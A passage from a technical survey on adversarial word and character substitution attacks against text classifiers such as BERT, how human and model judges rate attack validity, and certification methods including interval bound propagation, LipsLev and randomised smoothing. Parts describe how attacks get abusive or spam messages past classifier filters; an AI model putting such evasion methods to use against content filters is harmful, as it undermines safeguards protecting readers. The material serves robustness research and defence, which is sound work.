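- Similarity between word vectors separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. It scored only 0.63 at separating them from wrong-sense synonyms.
- USE similarity between sentences was nearly the same whether the replacements were synonyms or antonyms. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or more, and attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower.
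- LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found an average of 0.97 errors in sentences where Chiang and Lee had deliberately put 4.37 verbs into the wrong form.

The similarity scores carry some information, since Hauser and colleagues found that workers accepted swaps more often when either the word similarity or the USE similarity was higher. But an attack searches for texts that pass the filter and fool the classifier, so it tends to find the filter's mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) tests the filters by attacking them directly, replacing words with antonyms while keeping the sentence embedding as close as possible to the original's.

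### Success under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose new thresholds for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole passages, and added a grammar check with LanguageTool. The original minimum for words was 0.5 according to both Morris and Hauser, although Jin and colleagues give 0.7 in their description of the attack.

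| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter | Success rate, original | Success rate, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Removing only the word threshold raised the success rate on IMDB the most, from 13.9% to 87.1%. Removing only the passage threshold raised it to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%. LanguageTool detected no new errors in the stricter attack's texts, but Chiang and Lee found that many of the attack's replacements were ungrammatical verb forms that LanguageTool had missed.

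Hauser and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues' stricter thresholds also remove swaps that workers considered acceptable. Morris and colleagues therefore measured robustness on a smaller set of perturbations, in which a larger share of the texts preserve meaning. Their success rates do not measure how often attacks produce valid errors under the original constraints.

TextFooler originally checked how similar each version of a text was only to the previous version, which accounted for much of its success. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original text and kept the same thresholds, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. The remaining successes may depend partly on unfamiliar words. On AG News, TextFooler's replacements had a median of 18 occurrences in the training data, compared with 736 for the words they replaced.

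This evidence does not show that BERT is robust. Invalid texts are poor evidence that a classifier is fragile, but removing them does not rule out errors on valid texts. The 49% attack success rate on Yelp is also high, although Hauser and colleagues consider the thresholds used there lenient.

Looser constraints also explain why TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the genetic attack's. TextFooler allowed more distant replacements, while the genetic attack required a word similarity of 0.75. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on MR with identical constraints. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's greedy search 91.1%. With the stricter constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic search succeeded more often in both cases but needed at least 40 times as many queries.

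### Correcting the success rate

An evaluator who has both a success rate s and a share v of successful texts that people judge valid can multiply them:

share of inputs with a confirmed valid error = s × v

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of 1,000 correctly labelled reviews, and 30% of the resulting texts are valid. The classifier is confirmed to mislabel a valid text for 240 reviews, or 24%. The attack found only an invalid text for another 560 and nothing for the remaining 200.

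The true share of reviews with a valid error may be much higher than 24%, because most attacks stop at the first text that changes the label. In an example from Morris and colleagues, BERT labelled a film review containing "some clever bits" as negative. TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", BERT switched to positive, and the attack stopped. The stricter attack changed "bits" to "traits" instead, which also switched BERT to positive. If a judge rejects "smithereens" and nobody looks for another replacement, the review isn't counted, even though "traits" is a much better replacement that also changes the label.

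So at least 24% of these reviews have a valid error, and robust accuracy over the valid texts is at most 76%. The uncorrected accuracy under attack, 20%, counts 560 invalid texts as failures, so it is not an upper bound on robust accuracy over the valid texts. It is still an upper bound on robust accuracy over all texts the attack's constraints allow, but that measure counts it as an error when a classifier correctly changes its answer.

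People usually judge only a sample of the texts, which adds sampling error. If they judge 200 texts and find 30% valid, the 95% interval for v is about 24% to 36%, and the confirmed error rate is between 19% and 29%. Judges also make mistakes, so it helps to mix in unaltered texts, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did, to see how often they disagree with the dataset's labels for those texts. An evaluator can raise the lower bound by letting the attack continue after its first success and having people judge several texts per review.

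The result also depends heavily on what the judges are asked. TextFooler had a 90.5% success rate on Yelp in Hauser and colleagues' study. Multiplying this by their estimate that 4% of texts preserve meaning gives a confirmed error rate of under 4%. Multiplying it instead by the 85.9% of texts that kept their label in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study gives 78%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and texts, but it is hard to call either figure the corrected success rate without saying whether validity means preserving meaning or keeping the label.

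### What a real attacker needs

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that security research has been enforcing the wrong constraints. An abusive message works if it gets past the filter and the recipient understands it, even if the recipient notices that the text looks strange. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries over keeping changes small and the writing fluent.

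Their human ratings of validity, on a scale from 0 to 2, show that the usual word-level attacks can do badly on the most important requirement. The ratings also show that two attacks with almost the same success rate can pose very different threats. On a hate-speech dataset, BERT-Attack fooled the classifier 56.8% of the time and a mild version of the character-level attack DeepWordBug fooled it 56.4% of the time. For toxic messages, BERT-Attack's texts scored 0.35 for validity and DeepWordBug's scored 1.45.

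This argument weakens the requirement that a text look natural but not step 3, because an abusive message that no longer reads as abusive has not really evaded the filter. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. Dyrmishi and colleagues go further and treat a natural appearance as necessary for such texts, because a reader who suspects a phishing email is unlikely to act on it. By that standard, the attacks they tested did poorly, since readers suspected 60% of the altered texts.

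The required kind of validity depends on what the classifier is for:

| Purpose of the test | What the altered text must keep | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering abusive messages | The abusive meaning | Fluency and the number of changes |
| Filtering phishing or fake news | The deception and a natural appearance | The exact wording |
| Detecting plagiarism | The meaning and correct grammar | The number of changes |
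| Classifying customers' reviews | The sentiment, in words a customer might use | Details that do not affect the sentiment |

An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label.

Altered texts can also serve as training data, where wrong labels train the classifier to make mistakes. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler texts to the MR training set, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell. Adding 825 texts from the stricter attack raised that accuracy slightly. Neither addition significantly changed robustness.

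### Language models as judges

Human judgements are expensive, and when an attack tries thousands of variants, it is impractical for a person to approve each one. A language model could do the judging if it agreed well enough with people. Three studies from 2026 measured such agreement on related tasks, but none of the tasks was judging whether an altered text keeps its label. The studies report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

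In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a language model and six people judged whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them. Kappa for the outcome of the disputed claim was 0.52 between a model and a person and 0.54 between two people. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) asked whether a chatbot had held its position or given in, and found a kappa of 0.41 to 0.47 between a model and people, compared with 0.40 between people.

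The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but agreement was not very high in two of the three studies. The human comparisons were also small. In *EUDAIMONIA*, each pair of people shared 30 items, and kappa was 0.63 for one pair and 0.93 for another.

Adversarial texts may be harder to judge, because attacks select texts that mislead a language model. A judge that resembles the target classifier may be misled in the same way, decide that the label has changed, and reject a valid text. If the classifier under test also judged validity, it would reject every successful attack, and the corrected success rate would always be zero. Agreement between the judge and people on ordinary chatbot replies cannot rule out this problem, so an evaluator would need to compare their judgments on successful adversarial texts.

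## Certificates from bounds on the network

When a text has too many variants to test one by one, a proof based on the classifier's weights can certify that no permitted change pushes the margin below zero. This certificate holds with certainty, unlike those of Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, which hold with high probability.

Invalid texts in B(x) are less of a problem for certificates than for attacks. If a classifier gives every member of B(x) the correct label for x, it also gives that label to the valid members, so certified accuracy is still a lower bound on robust accuracy over the valid texts. However, training for certificates pushes the classifier to keep its label on variants that should have a different one.

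### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number inside the network with a lower and an upper limit. Researchers first used it on image classifiers, and two groups adapted it to text in 2019.

Suppose a review consists of the single word "good", with the synonym set "fine" and "decent", and each word's embedding has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. The vectors are (2, 1) for "good", (1, 2) for "fine" and (1, 1) for "decent". In the smallest box containing all three, each coordinate ranges from 1 to 2. The box also contains points that are not the embedding of any word, such as (2, 2).

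The first layer computes two numbers:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

h₂ = x₂ − x₁

A weighted sum is smallest when each input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. So h₁ is at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and at most 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, while h₂ lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 2 − 1 = 1. A ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both limits gives the new limits, which are 1 to 3 for h₁ and 0 to 1 for h₂. If the margin is 2h₁ − h₂, it is at least 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so no synonym can change the label.

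| Input | h₁ after ReLU | h₂ after ReLU | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| fine | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| decent | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole box | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 6 |

The smallest actual margin is 2, but the proof guarantees only 1. The lower limit combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at (1, 1), with the largest h₂, which occurs at (1, 2), although no input produces both. If the last layer also subtracted 1.2, the three words would have margins of 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8. These are all positive, so the review would still be robust, but the lower limit would be −0.2 and the proof could not certify it.

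For a layer with weights a, constant b and input limits l and u, the output limits are μ − r and μ + r, where

μ = ½ a · (l + u) + b and r = ½ |a| · (u − l)

Jia and colleagues added rules for the other operations that text classifiers use. For example, the minimum and maximum of the product of two uncertain numbers each occur at one of the four combinations of their limits. With these rules, IBP can handle LSTMs and simple attention layers.

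### Word substitutions on IMDB

Jia and colleagues let every word in a review change at once, each to one of up to eight neighbours in an embedding space that keeps antonyms apart. They used a language model to rule out replacements that made the text much less probable. A simpler defence is to give all neighbouring words the same vector, but because each neighbour has other neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would then share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

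They tested convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews and compared IBP with a genetic attack.

| Training | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| For interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The bounds for the third network leave only eight of the 1,000 reviews undecided. For the second network, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, a range too wide to tell us much. IBP is therefore more useful for building a provably robust classifier than for measuring the robustness of an existing one.

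The training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and an upper limit on the worst loss in the box:

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the worst-case loss

The weight κ and the box size both start at zero and grow during training. Using the full box from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points. The network also needs a learned layer that rearranges the word vectors before IBP computes the boxes, so that each synonym set fills its box more closely. Without this layer, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on the development set.

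Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. These results are from 2019 and apply to small networks, and Jia and colleagues left inserted and deleted words to future work.

### Typos and the shape of the region

A box works for synonyms because each word has its own short list of synonyms and all the words may change at once. A box fits badly if the perturbation set allows only a few changes. Suppose a text has two symbols, each with an embedding of 0, and a typo changes a 0 to a 1. With at most one typo, the possible inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (1, 1), where both symbols have changed.

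Huang, Stanforth and colleagues replaced the box with a simplex, here the triangle whose corners are the three possible inputs. This triangle excludes (1, 1). To allow two typos, they doubled each corner's distance from the original, giving (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The larger triangle includes (1, 1), as it must, but also points like (2, 0) that correspond to no text. The method runs every corner through the first layer, takes the smallest and largest results, and continues with ordinary intervals.

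On AG News with up to two typos, a network trained for these bounds had an exact robust accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 65.1% for ordinary training and 81.6% for training against HotFlip. Its accuracy on unaltered text fell by only about two points. But the perturbation sets were small, with at most 722 one-typo variants of any news item.

Huang and colleagues also found that the bounds were very loose for networks without this training. They suspected that synonyms were too far apart in the embedding space, which makes the simplex large. Moving synonyms closer together raised the share of sentences that IBP could verify by up to 33.2%.

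### Arbitrary replacements and insertions

If any word may replace any other, the box at every position must contain the whole vocabulary. "The movie was good" then has the same box as "the movie was bad" and every other four-word text. A certificate over this box would prove that the classifier gives all four-word texts the same label, which no useful classifier does. Limiting replacements to one doesn't shrink the box, because that replacement could be at any position.

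Insertions cause a separate problem because a box limits a fixed number of coordinates, and a text with an extra word has more. Abad Rocamora and colleagues worked around this by running every altered text through the network up to the pooling layer, which combines all positions into one vector of fixed length, and drawing the box there. If one edit can substitute or insert any character, or delete one, an AG News item has up to 85,686 variants. Running the network on each of them takes as long as an exhaustive search, which would give the exact answer.

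Depth also widens the intervals. If each layer doubled their width, twelve layers would make them 4,096 times as wide. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for IBP on BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth.

### A radius from the margin

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, avoids boxes altogether. It computes an upper bound L on how much one character edit can change the margin. For any altered text x′,

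m(x′, y) ≥ m(x, y) − L × d(x, x′)

where d is the character-level Levenshtein distance. The label cannot change while the right-hand side is positive, so the certified radius is

radius = floor( m(x, y) / L )

If the quotient is exactly a whole number, the inequality allows a tie at that distance. With more than two labels, each rival label has its own margin and L, and the certified radius is the smallest of the resulting radii.

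The classifier gives each character a vector, passes the vectors through one or more convolutional layers with ReLUs, adds up the results over all positions, and multiplies the sum by a set of weights for each label. To follow an edit through these steps, LipsLev uses the ERP distance, which extends Levenshtein distance to sequences of vectors. The constant is a product with one factor per layer:

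1. At the embedding layer, the factor M(E) is the largest ERP distance that one edit can cause, which is either the norm of one character's vector or the norm of the difference between two.
2. A convolutional layer multiplies q neighbouring vectors by q matrices and adds the results. Each input vector therefore affects q outputs, once through each matrix, and the factor M(K) is the sum of the norms of the q matrices.
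3. The ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so its factor is 1.
4. The sum over positions changes by no more than the ERP distance between the two sequences, so its factor is also 1.
5. At the output, the factor is the norm of the difference between the weights w of the correct label and those of its rival.

For a classifier with one convolutional layer, this gives

L = M(E) × M(K) × ‖w_y − w_k‖

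where k is the rival label. Suppose that the costliest edit to the embeddings is 2, the convolution has three matrices with norms of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and the output factor is 0.4. Then L = 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. A text with a margin of 3.0 has a certified radius of floor(2.5) = 2, so no two typos can change its label. A text with a margin of 1.1 gets a radius of 0.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the same edit has its largest possible effect at every layer. Brau and colleagues explain that this is usually far too pessimistic. With ordinary training on SST-2, the product was between 129 and 2,850, depending on the norm, and LipsLev could certify nothing.

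Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's factor throughout training, which keeps L at or below 1. Making the weights larger then cannot reduce the loss, so the network has to learn features that separate the labels by more than a few edits. Dividing the outputs only after training would not help, because the margin would shrink in the same proportion as L.

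They also tried adding a penalty for a large L to the training loss. With one setting, certified accuracy on SST-2 reached 55.7%, compared with 7.3% for the layer-by-layer division. But that classifier was only 56.2% accurate on unaltered text, and a constant classifier, which always gives the more common label, scores 55.7%. Reports of certified accuracy, like those of robust accuracy, should therefore include the constant classifier's score.

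### Certificates beside the exact answer

The LipsLev experiments include all the relevant bounds. They use Charmer, a character-level attack published in 2024, and an exhaustive search that gives the exact robust accuracy for one edit. Each score is an average over three trained networks, tested on the first 1,000 texts (50 for Fake-News, a collection from a Kaggle competition). The letter p denotes the norm used to measure vectors.

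| Dataset, norm | Unaltered | Charmer, 1 edit | Exact, 1 edit | IBP, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | Charmer, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, p = ∞ | 65.23% | 47.90% | 47.87% | 27.77% | 32.33% | 32.97% | 11.60% |
| AG News, p = 1 | 69.63% | 54.47% | 54.43% | 18.93% | 34.50% | 37.77% | 12.53% |
| AG News, p = 2 | 74.80% | 62.20% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
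| SST-2, p = ∞ | 63.95% | 39.68% | 39.68% | 33.94% | 14.68% | 19.92% | 0.99% |
| SST-2, p = 1 | 69.69% | 45.26% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| SST-2, p = 2 | 69.95% | 48.81% | 48.78% | 16.06% | 14.57% | 30.70% | 0.73% |
| Fake-News, p = ∞ | 100.00% | 86.67% | 86.67% | 85.33% | 85.33% | 76.00% | 68.67% |
| Fake-News, p = 1 | 98.00% | 92.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |
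| Fake-News, p = 2 | 98.00% | 88.67% | 88.67% | 87.33% | 87.33% | 78.00% | 71.33% |
| IMDB, p = ∞ | 74.57% | 67.43% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
| IMDB, p = 1 | 69.57% | 61.17% | 61.00% | 47.30% | 28.73% | 52.20% | 6.80% |
| IMDB, p = 2 | 60.60% | 46.87% | 46.73% | 37.57% | 8.67% | 35.10% | 0.87% |

On AG News with p = 2, Charmer missed an error on only about one item in 1,000, so its attack score was almost exactly right, unlike HotFlip's on SST. Exhaustive search shows that about 621 items are robust to one edit. LipsLev certified 388 of these and IBP certified 291, so each left more than a third of the robust items uncertified.

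Charmer's accuracy here may not extend to larger perturbation sets. The worst single edit is fairly easy to find, and Charmer took 7 seconds per item, against 29 for trying every edit. With two edits, an AG News item can have billions of variants, and the exhaustive search ran out of time, so robust accuracy is only known to be between 13.93% and 46.47%. The one-edit results suggest that most of this gap comes from the certificate being loose, but nobody has checked.

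LipsLev is more useful for its speed than for its precision. It took about a hundredth of a second per item and was the only method here that could certify two edits. With one edit, an evaluator who has 29 seconds per item can get the exact answer and doesn't need either certificate. LipsLev did best on Fake-News, where, with p = 1, it certified 76.0% of 1,000 texts at two edits, 24.1% at five and 4.3% at ten.

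LipsLev certified more AG News items than IBP, but IBP certified more SST-2 sentences and IMDB reviews, sometimes by a wide margin. The comparison is not entirely fair to IBP, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained all the networks for LipsLev. Training for IBP would have been impractical with so many variants, but IBP might have done better on networks trained for it.

All the classifiers in the table have a single convolutional layer, and training them to be certifiable lowers their clean accuracy. The best one for AG News is 74.8% accurate, compared with 88% to 91% for the small networks of Huang and colleagues. On SST-2, a network of the same kind reaches up to 89% with ordinary training, compared with about 70% in the table. Adding layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy.

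Longer texts were easier to certify. The certified AG News items averaged 259 characters and the others 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text, and the exhaustive search shows a similar pattern. The network's design probably also contributes. It sums its features over all positions, so the margin can grow with the length of the text while L stays the same.

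### The maximal safe radius

A certified radius is a lower bound on a quantity called the maximal safe radius, the largest distance within which no altered text changes the label:

MSR(x) = max { r : f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r }

Any successful attack on a text gives an upper bound on its MSR. The robust accuracy for r edits is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and whose MSR is at least r. The MSRs of the individual texts therefore give robust accuracy at every distance, but their average does not. If five correctly labelled reviews have MSRs of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 18, the average is 4, but only one review withstands two edits.

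According to Sun and Ruan's *TextVerifier* (2023), La Malfa and colleagues measured robustness in 2020 by the maximal safe radius in embedding space. Sun and Ruan instead count changed words and allow only replacements from a synonym set.

One method tests every version of the text with one word replaced, then every version with two, and so on. If no version with p replacements changes the label, the lower bound rises to p. A greedy attack then looks for a version with more replacements that does change the label, which gives an upper bound. An evaluator can stop at any time and keep the current bounds, and if the search continues, the bounds eventually meet. Because the method only runs the classifier and reads its confidence scores, it doesn't depend on the architecture.

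The method's weakness is that the number of texts grows quickly with the number of replacements. A review with 20 replaceable words and ten synonyms for each has 200 variants with one replacement, 19,000 with two and 1.14 million with three. With 100 replaceable words, three replacements give about 160 million variants. The lower bound is therefore likely to stop at two or three words on long reviews, where a robust classifier would need a higher one.

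Readers should also check which distance a paper reports as the safe radius. Sun and Ruan define it as the largest distance without an error, but also treat the distance to the nearest error as the safe radius. The two differ by one because distance is counted in whole words. If the nearest error is three words away, only changes of up to two words are safe.

### Tokenisers and transformers

LipsLev does not cover the transformers that most current classifiers use, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons. A tokeniser merges characters before the network receives them, so a certificate for typos also needs a bound on how many tokens one typo can change. Without a tokeniser, transformers do poorly because they must classify long texts character by character. Standard self-attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant over all real vectors. For images, researchers have changed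 the attention layer or computed a constant that holds only near one input, but it is not obvious how to do either with Levenshtein distance.

Two earlier projects, by Shi and colleagues (2020) and Bonaert and colleagues (2021), verified transformers against synonym swaps. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe this work as using interval bounds and zonotopes, which are regions that record how several numbers depend on the same inputs. Such records are valuable for attention because it multiplies numbers that all vary with the same words, and separate intervals don't record how those numbers vary together.

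The one-word review shows how much this can help. With the extra 1.2 subtracted, IBP gave a lower limit of −0.2, although the true minimum was 0.8. One can instead keep the margin as a formula in the inputs. Since h₂ lies between −1 and 1 before the ReLU, its value after the ReLU is at most ½h₂ + ½. Substituting this into the margin gives

margin ≥ 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ½(x₂ − x₁) − ½ − 1.2 = 2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 3.7

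The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where it equals 0.3, so the certificate now succeeds with the same box and network. A better bound of this kind still needs a box to start from, so it does not help certify robustness to insertions. Both projects dealt only with replacements.

Another approach leaves the transformer unverified. The transformer turns each sentence into one vector, a small network classifies the vector, and a verifier proves that the small network gives the same label throughout some region around that vector. All sentences have vectors of the same size, so insertions and paraphrases cause no difficulty. However, the region may contain few real sentences, a problem Casadio and colleagues have studied. An evaluator can check by embedding a set of paraphrases and counting how many land inside the region. If 2 of 50 do, the proof covers only those two, regardless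 of the region's volume. Enlarging the region takes in more paraphrases but may also include sentences with the opposite meaning.

*WARP* (2026) applies the margin-and-constant argument inside a transformer. It changes the weights of an inner layer until a chosen set of inputs all have the correct label with a margin of at least γ. The later part of the network, from that layer to the output, has a Lipschitz constant of at most

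L = ‖W̃‖ × ‖W_c‖ × L_σ

where W̃ is the repaired weight matrix, W_c is the matrix that produces the scores, and L_σ is the constant of the activation function between them. No attention layer appears in this product, which is why it is finite. The label is then safe within a distance of γ / (2L) of each repaired input's internal vector. If γ is 0.6, the two matrices have norms of 3 and 2, and L_σ is 1, the radius is 0.05.

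That distance is between internal vectors and doesn't correspond to a fixed number of typos or changed words. To bound how far a typo can move the vector, the calculation would have to include the attention layers it now leaves out. An evaluator could run one typo through those layers and check whether the resulting vector falls within 0.05 of the original, but it would be just as easy to run the last layers too and read the label.

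## Certificates from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that makes many randomly altered copies of a text, labels each copy with an existing model, and takes a vote. Two similar texts produce many of the same copies, so their votes cannot differ by much, and that limit gives a certificate. Deriving the certificate does not require the network's weights, unlike proofs that carry bounds through the network's layers.

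### Voting on altered copies

The existing model is the base classifier, and the one that votes is the smoothed classifier. For a text x, the vote share of label y is

p_y(x) = Pr[ base(z) = y ]

where z is a random copy of x. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label with the largest share. The random changes may delete words, hide them behind a mask marker, or replace them with other words.

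Suppose the smoothing deletes each word of "the movie was good" with probability 0.9, and the base classifier answers positive if the text contains "good" and negative otherwise. The base classifier labels the full review correctly, but "good" appears in only 10% of the altered copies, so the smoothed classifier labels the review negative. Developers therefore usually train the base classifier on altered copies, so that it learns to use whatever words remain.

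A certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier could mislabel every complete IMDB review without affecting the vote, because if each word has a 90% chance of being deleted, a 231-word review stays intact with probability 10^−231. Smoothing therefore cannot measure the robustness of a classifier already in use, unless its owner replaces it with the smoothed version. An evaluator also cannot pair the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy with the base classifier's accuracy under attack, because the two bounds would apply to different classifiers.

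### Deriving the deletion certificate

Let p be the probability that the smoothing deletes any given word, independently of the others. Suppose an attacker replaces r words of x, which gives x′. Now delete the same positions from both texts. All r altered words vanish with probability p^r, and the two copies are then identical, so the base classifier gives them the same label. Its answers can differ only in the remaining cases, so each vote share can move by at most

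|p_y(x′) − p_y(x)| ≤ 1 − p^r

In the worst case, the leading label loses this much and the runner-up gains it. If their shares on the original text are p₁ and p₂, the answer holds while

p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − p^r)

Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give a gap of 0.8. With p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.69 for four substitutions and 0.82 for five, so the certified radius is 4. With p = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.0 for one substitution, so the radius is 0.

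Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, prove a result of this kind for any number of labels, extending earlier work on two-label malware detection. Their Theorem 2 gives the radius as

r = floor( log_p ( 1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2 ) )

For a gap of 0.8, the logarithm is 4.85 when p = 0.9 and 0.74 when p = 0.5. Rounding down gives the same radii of 4 and 0.

The gap can never exceed 1, so p^r must be more than one half, where p is the deletion rate. However confident the vote, the radius therefore cannot exceed 0 at a deletion rate of 50%, 3 at 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%, so large radii require deleting most of the text.

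Insertions and deletions need a small change to the argument, because the two texts no longer line up position by position. If the attacker inserts r words, the smoothing deletes all of them with probability p^r, and what is left is distributed exactly like a copy of the original. The gap on the altered text is then at least

p^r × (p₁ − p₂) − (1 − p^r)

If the attacker deletes r words, a copy of the original loses those same words with probability p^r, in which case it is distributed like a copy of the altered text. The answer stays the same as long as p₁ − p₂ > 1 − p^r.

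In the example with p = 0.9, these conditions allow 5 insertions or 15 deletions, compared with 4 substitutions. Deletions are easiest to certify because the vote on the original already includes many copies without those words. By Theorem 2, r substitutions are the worst mixture of r edits, so the radius of 4 covers any combination of up to four insertions, deletions and substitutions.

### The confidence level

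A text of n words has 2^n deletion patterns, usually too many to compute the vote shares exactly. Huang, Marchant and colleagues use 1,000 random copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate the shares, then replace each estimate with a cautious limit from a 95% confidence interval. If the classifier gives 3,600 of the 4,000 copies one of two labels, the limits are about 0.89 for that label and 0.11 for the other, and with p = 0.9 the radius is still 4. If it gives the same share of only 100 copies that label, the limits are 0.82 and 0.18, and the radius falls to 3.

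The 95% confidence level means that, for each text, there is at most a 5% chance that an unlucky sample produces a radius that is too large. It does not mean that 5% of attacks succeed. Among 1,000 texts, up to 50 certificates could be wrong on average, so certified accuracy is a less secure lower bound here than with a deterministic proof. A stricter confidence level has little effect on the radius, which is still 4 at 99.9% in the example with 4,000 copies.

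The certificate also applies to the exact vote shares, whereas a deployed classifier estimates them from a finite number of copies each time. After the worst four substitutions in the example, the shares would be 0.556 and 0.444. With 100 copies, the classifier would then pick the wrong label about one time in eight, but with 1,000 copies it would almost never do so.

### What the certificates cover

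Ye, Gong and Liu's SAFER (2020) was among the first methods to apply smoothing to text, and it certifies robustness to synonym swaps. Zeng and colleagues' RanMASK (2023) masks a fixed share of the words and certifies robustness to a limited number of word replacements, whatever the new words are. CERT-ED deletes words at random and certifies robustness to insertions, deletions and substitutions. AdaptDel, a later method by the same researchers, varies the deletion rate with the text's length. Zhang and colleagues' Text-CRS (2024) applies smoothing to both word vectors and word order. Wang, Jin and colleagues' CluCERT (2026) applies smoothing to large language models.

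| Method | Altered texts the certificate is meant to cover |
|---|---|
| SAFER | Texts with words swapped for listed synonyms |
| RanMASK | Texts with up to r words replaced by any others |
| CERT-ED and AdaptDel | Texts within r insertions, deletions and substitutions of any words |
| Text-CRS | Texts with limited synonym swaps, reordering, insertions or deletions |
| CluCERT | Texts with up to r words replaced, counted in a shortened version of the original |

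A certificate that covers only substitutions does not cover a text with even one inserted word. In an example from Huang, Marchant and colleagues, an attack called Clare got a spam message past an unprotected classifier by inserting two words. CERT-ED had a certified radius of 3 for that message, so its certificate covered the altered version.

They also compare the number of texts within each radius, because RanMASK's radius is measured in substitutions and CERT-ED's in edits. With a vocabulary of 50,265 words, the median certificate for an IMDB review covers about 10^14.0 texts under RanMASK and at least 10^14.5 under CERT-ED, although both median radii are 2. Jia and colleagues' synonym sets for IMDB are far larger, with a median of 10^31 texts, but they exclude most texts within two edits of a review, such as one with an added "not".

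The Text-CRS deletion certificate limits how many word vectors change and how far words move in total. Deleting the first word of a ten-word text moves the other nine words forward one place each and the blank that replaces the deleted word back nine places, for a total of 18. The largest total the certificate can allow is the length of the input, here 10. Huang, Marchant and colleagues conclude that Text-CRS certifies no edits for texts of more than two words, and leave it out of their experiments.

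That conclusion is too strong for deletions, because their calculation assumes that the text fills the model's whole input. If the same ten words sit in an input with 128 places and the other places are blank, the total is still 18 but the limit could be as high as 128. Even in a full input, deleting a word near the end moves few others. The objection to the insertion certificate is more serious, because the vector changes that Text-CRS certified were smaller than the largest distance between two words. The certificate therefore can't cover the insertion of an arbitrary word.

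### CERT-ED on five datasets

The CERT-ED experiments use RoBERTa, a transformer encoder, as the base classifier. The datasets are AG News, IMDB, SpamAssassin (spam), LUN (unreliable news) and SatNews (satirical news). The table gives results at deletion or masking rates of 80% for AG News, 95% for SatNews and 90% for the others, the best of three rates tried. Radii are measured in words.

| Dataset | Average words | RoBERTa accuracy | RanMASK accuracy | RanMASK median radius | CERT-ED accuracy | CERT-ED median radius |
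|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.84% | 93.91% | 2 | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47% | 86.87% | 2 | 88.26% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.02% | 97.65% | 6 | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16% | 97.91% | 6 | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.22% | 90.10% | 7 | 92.07% | 8 |

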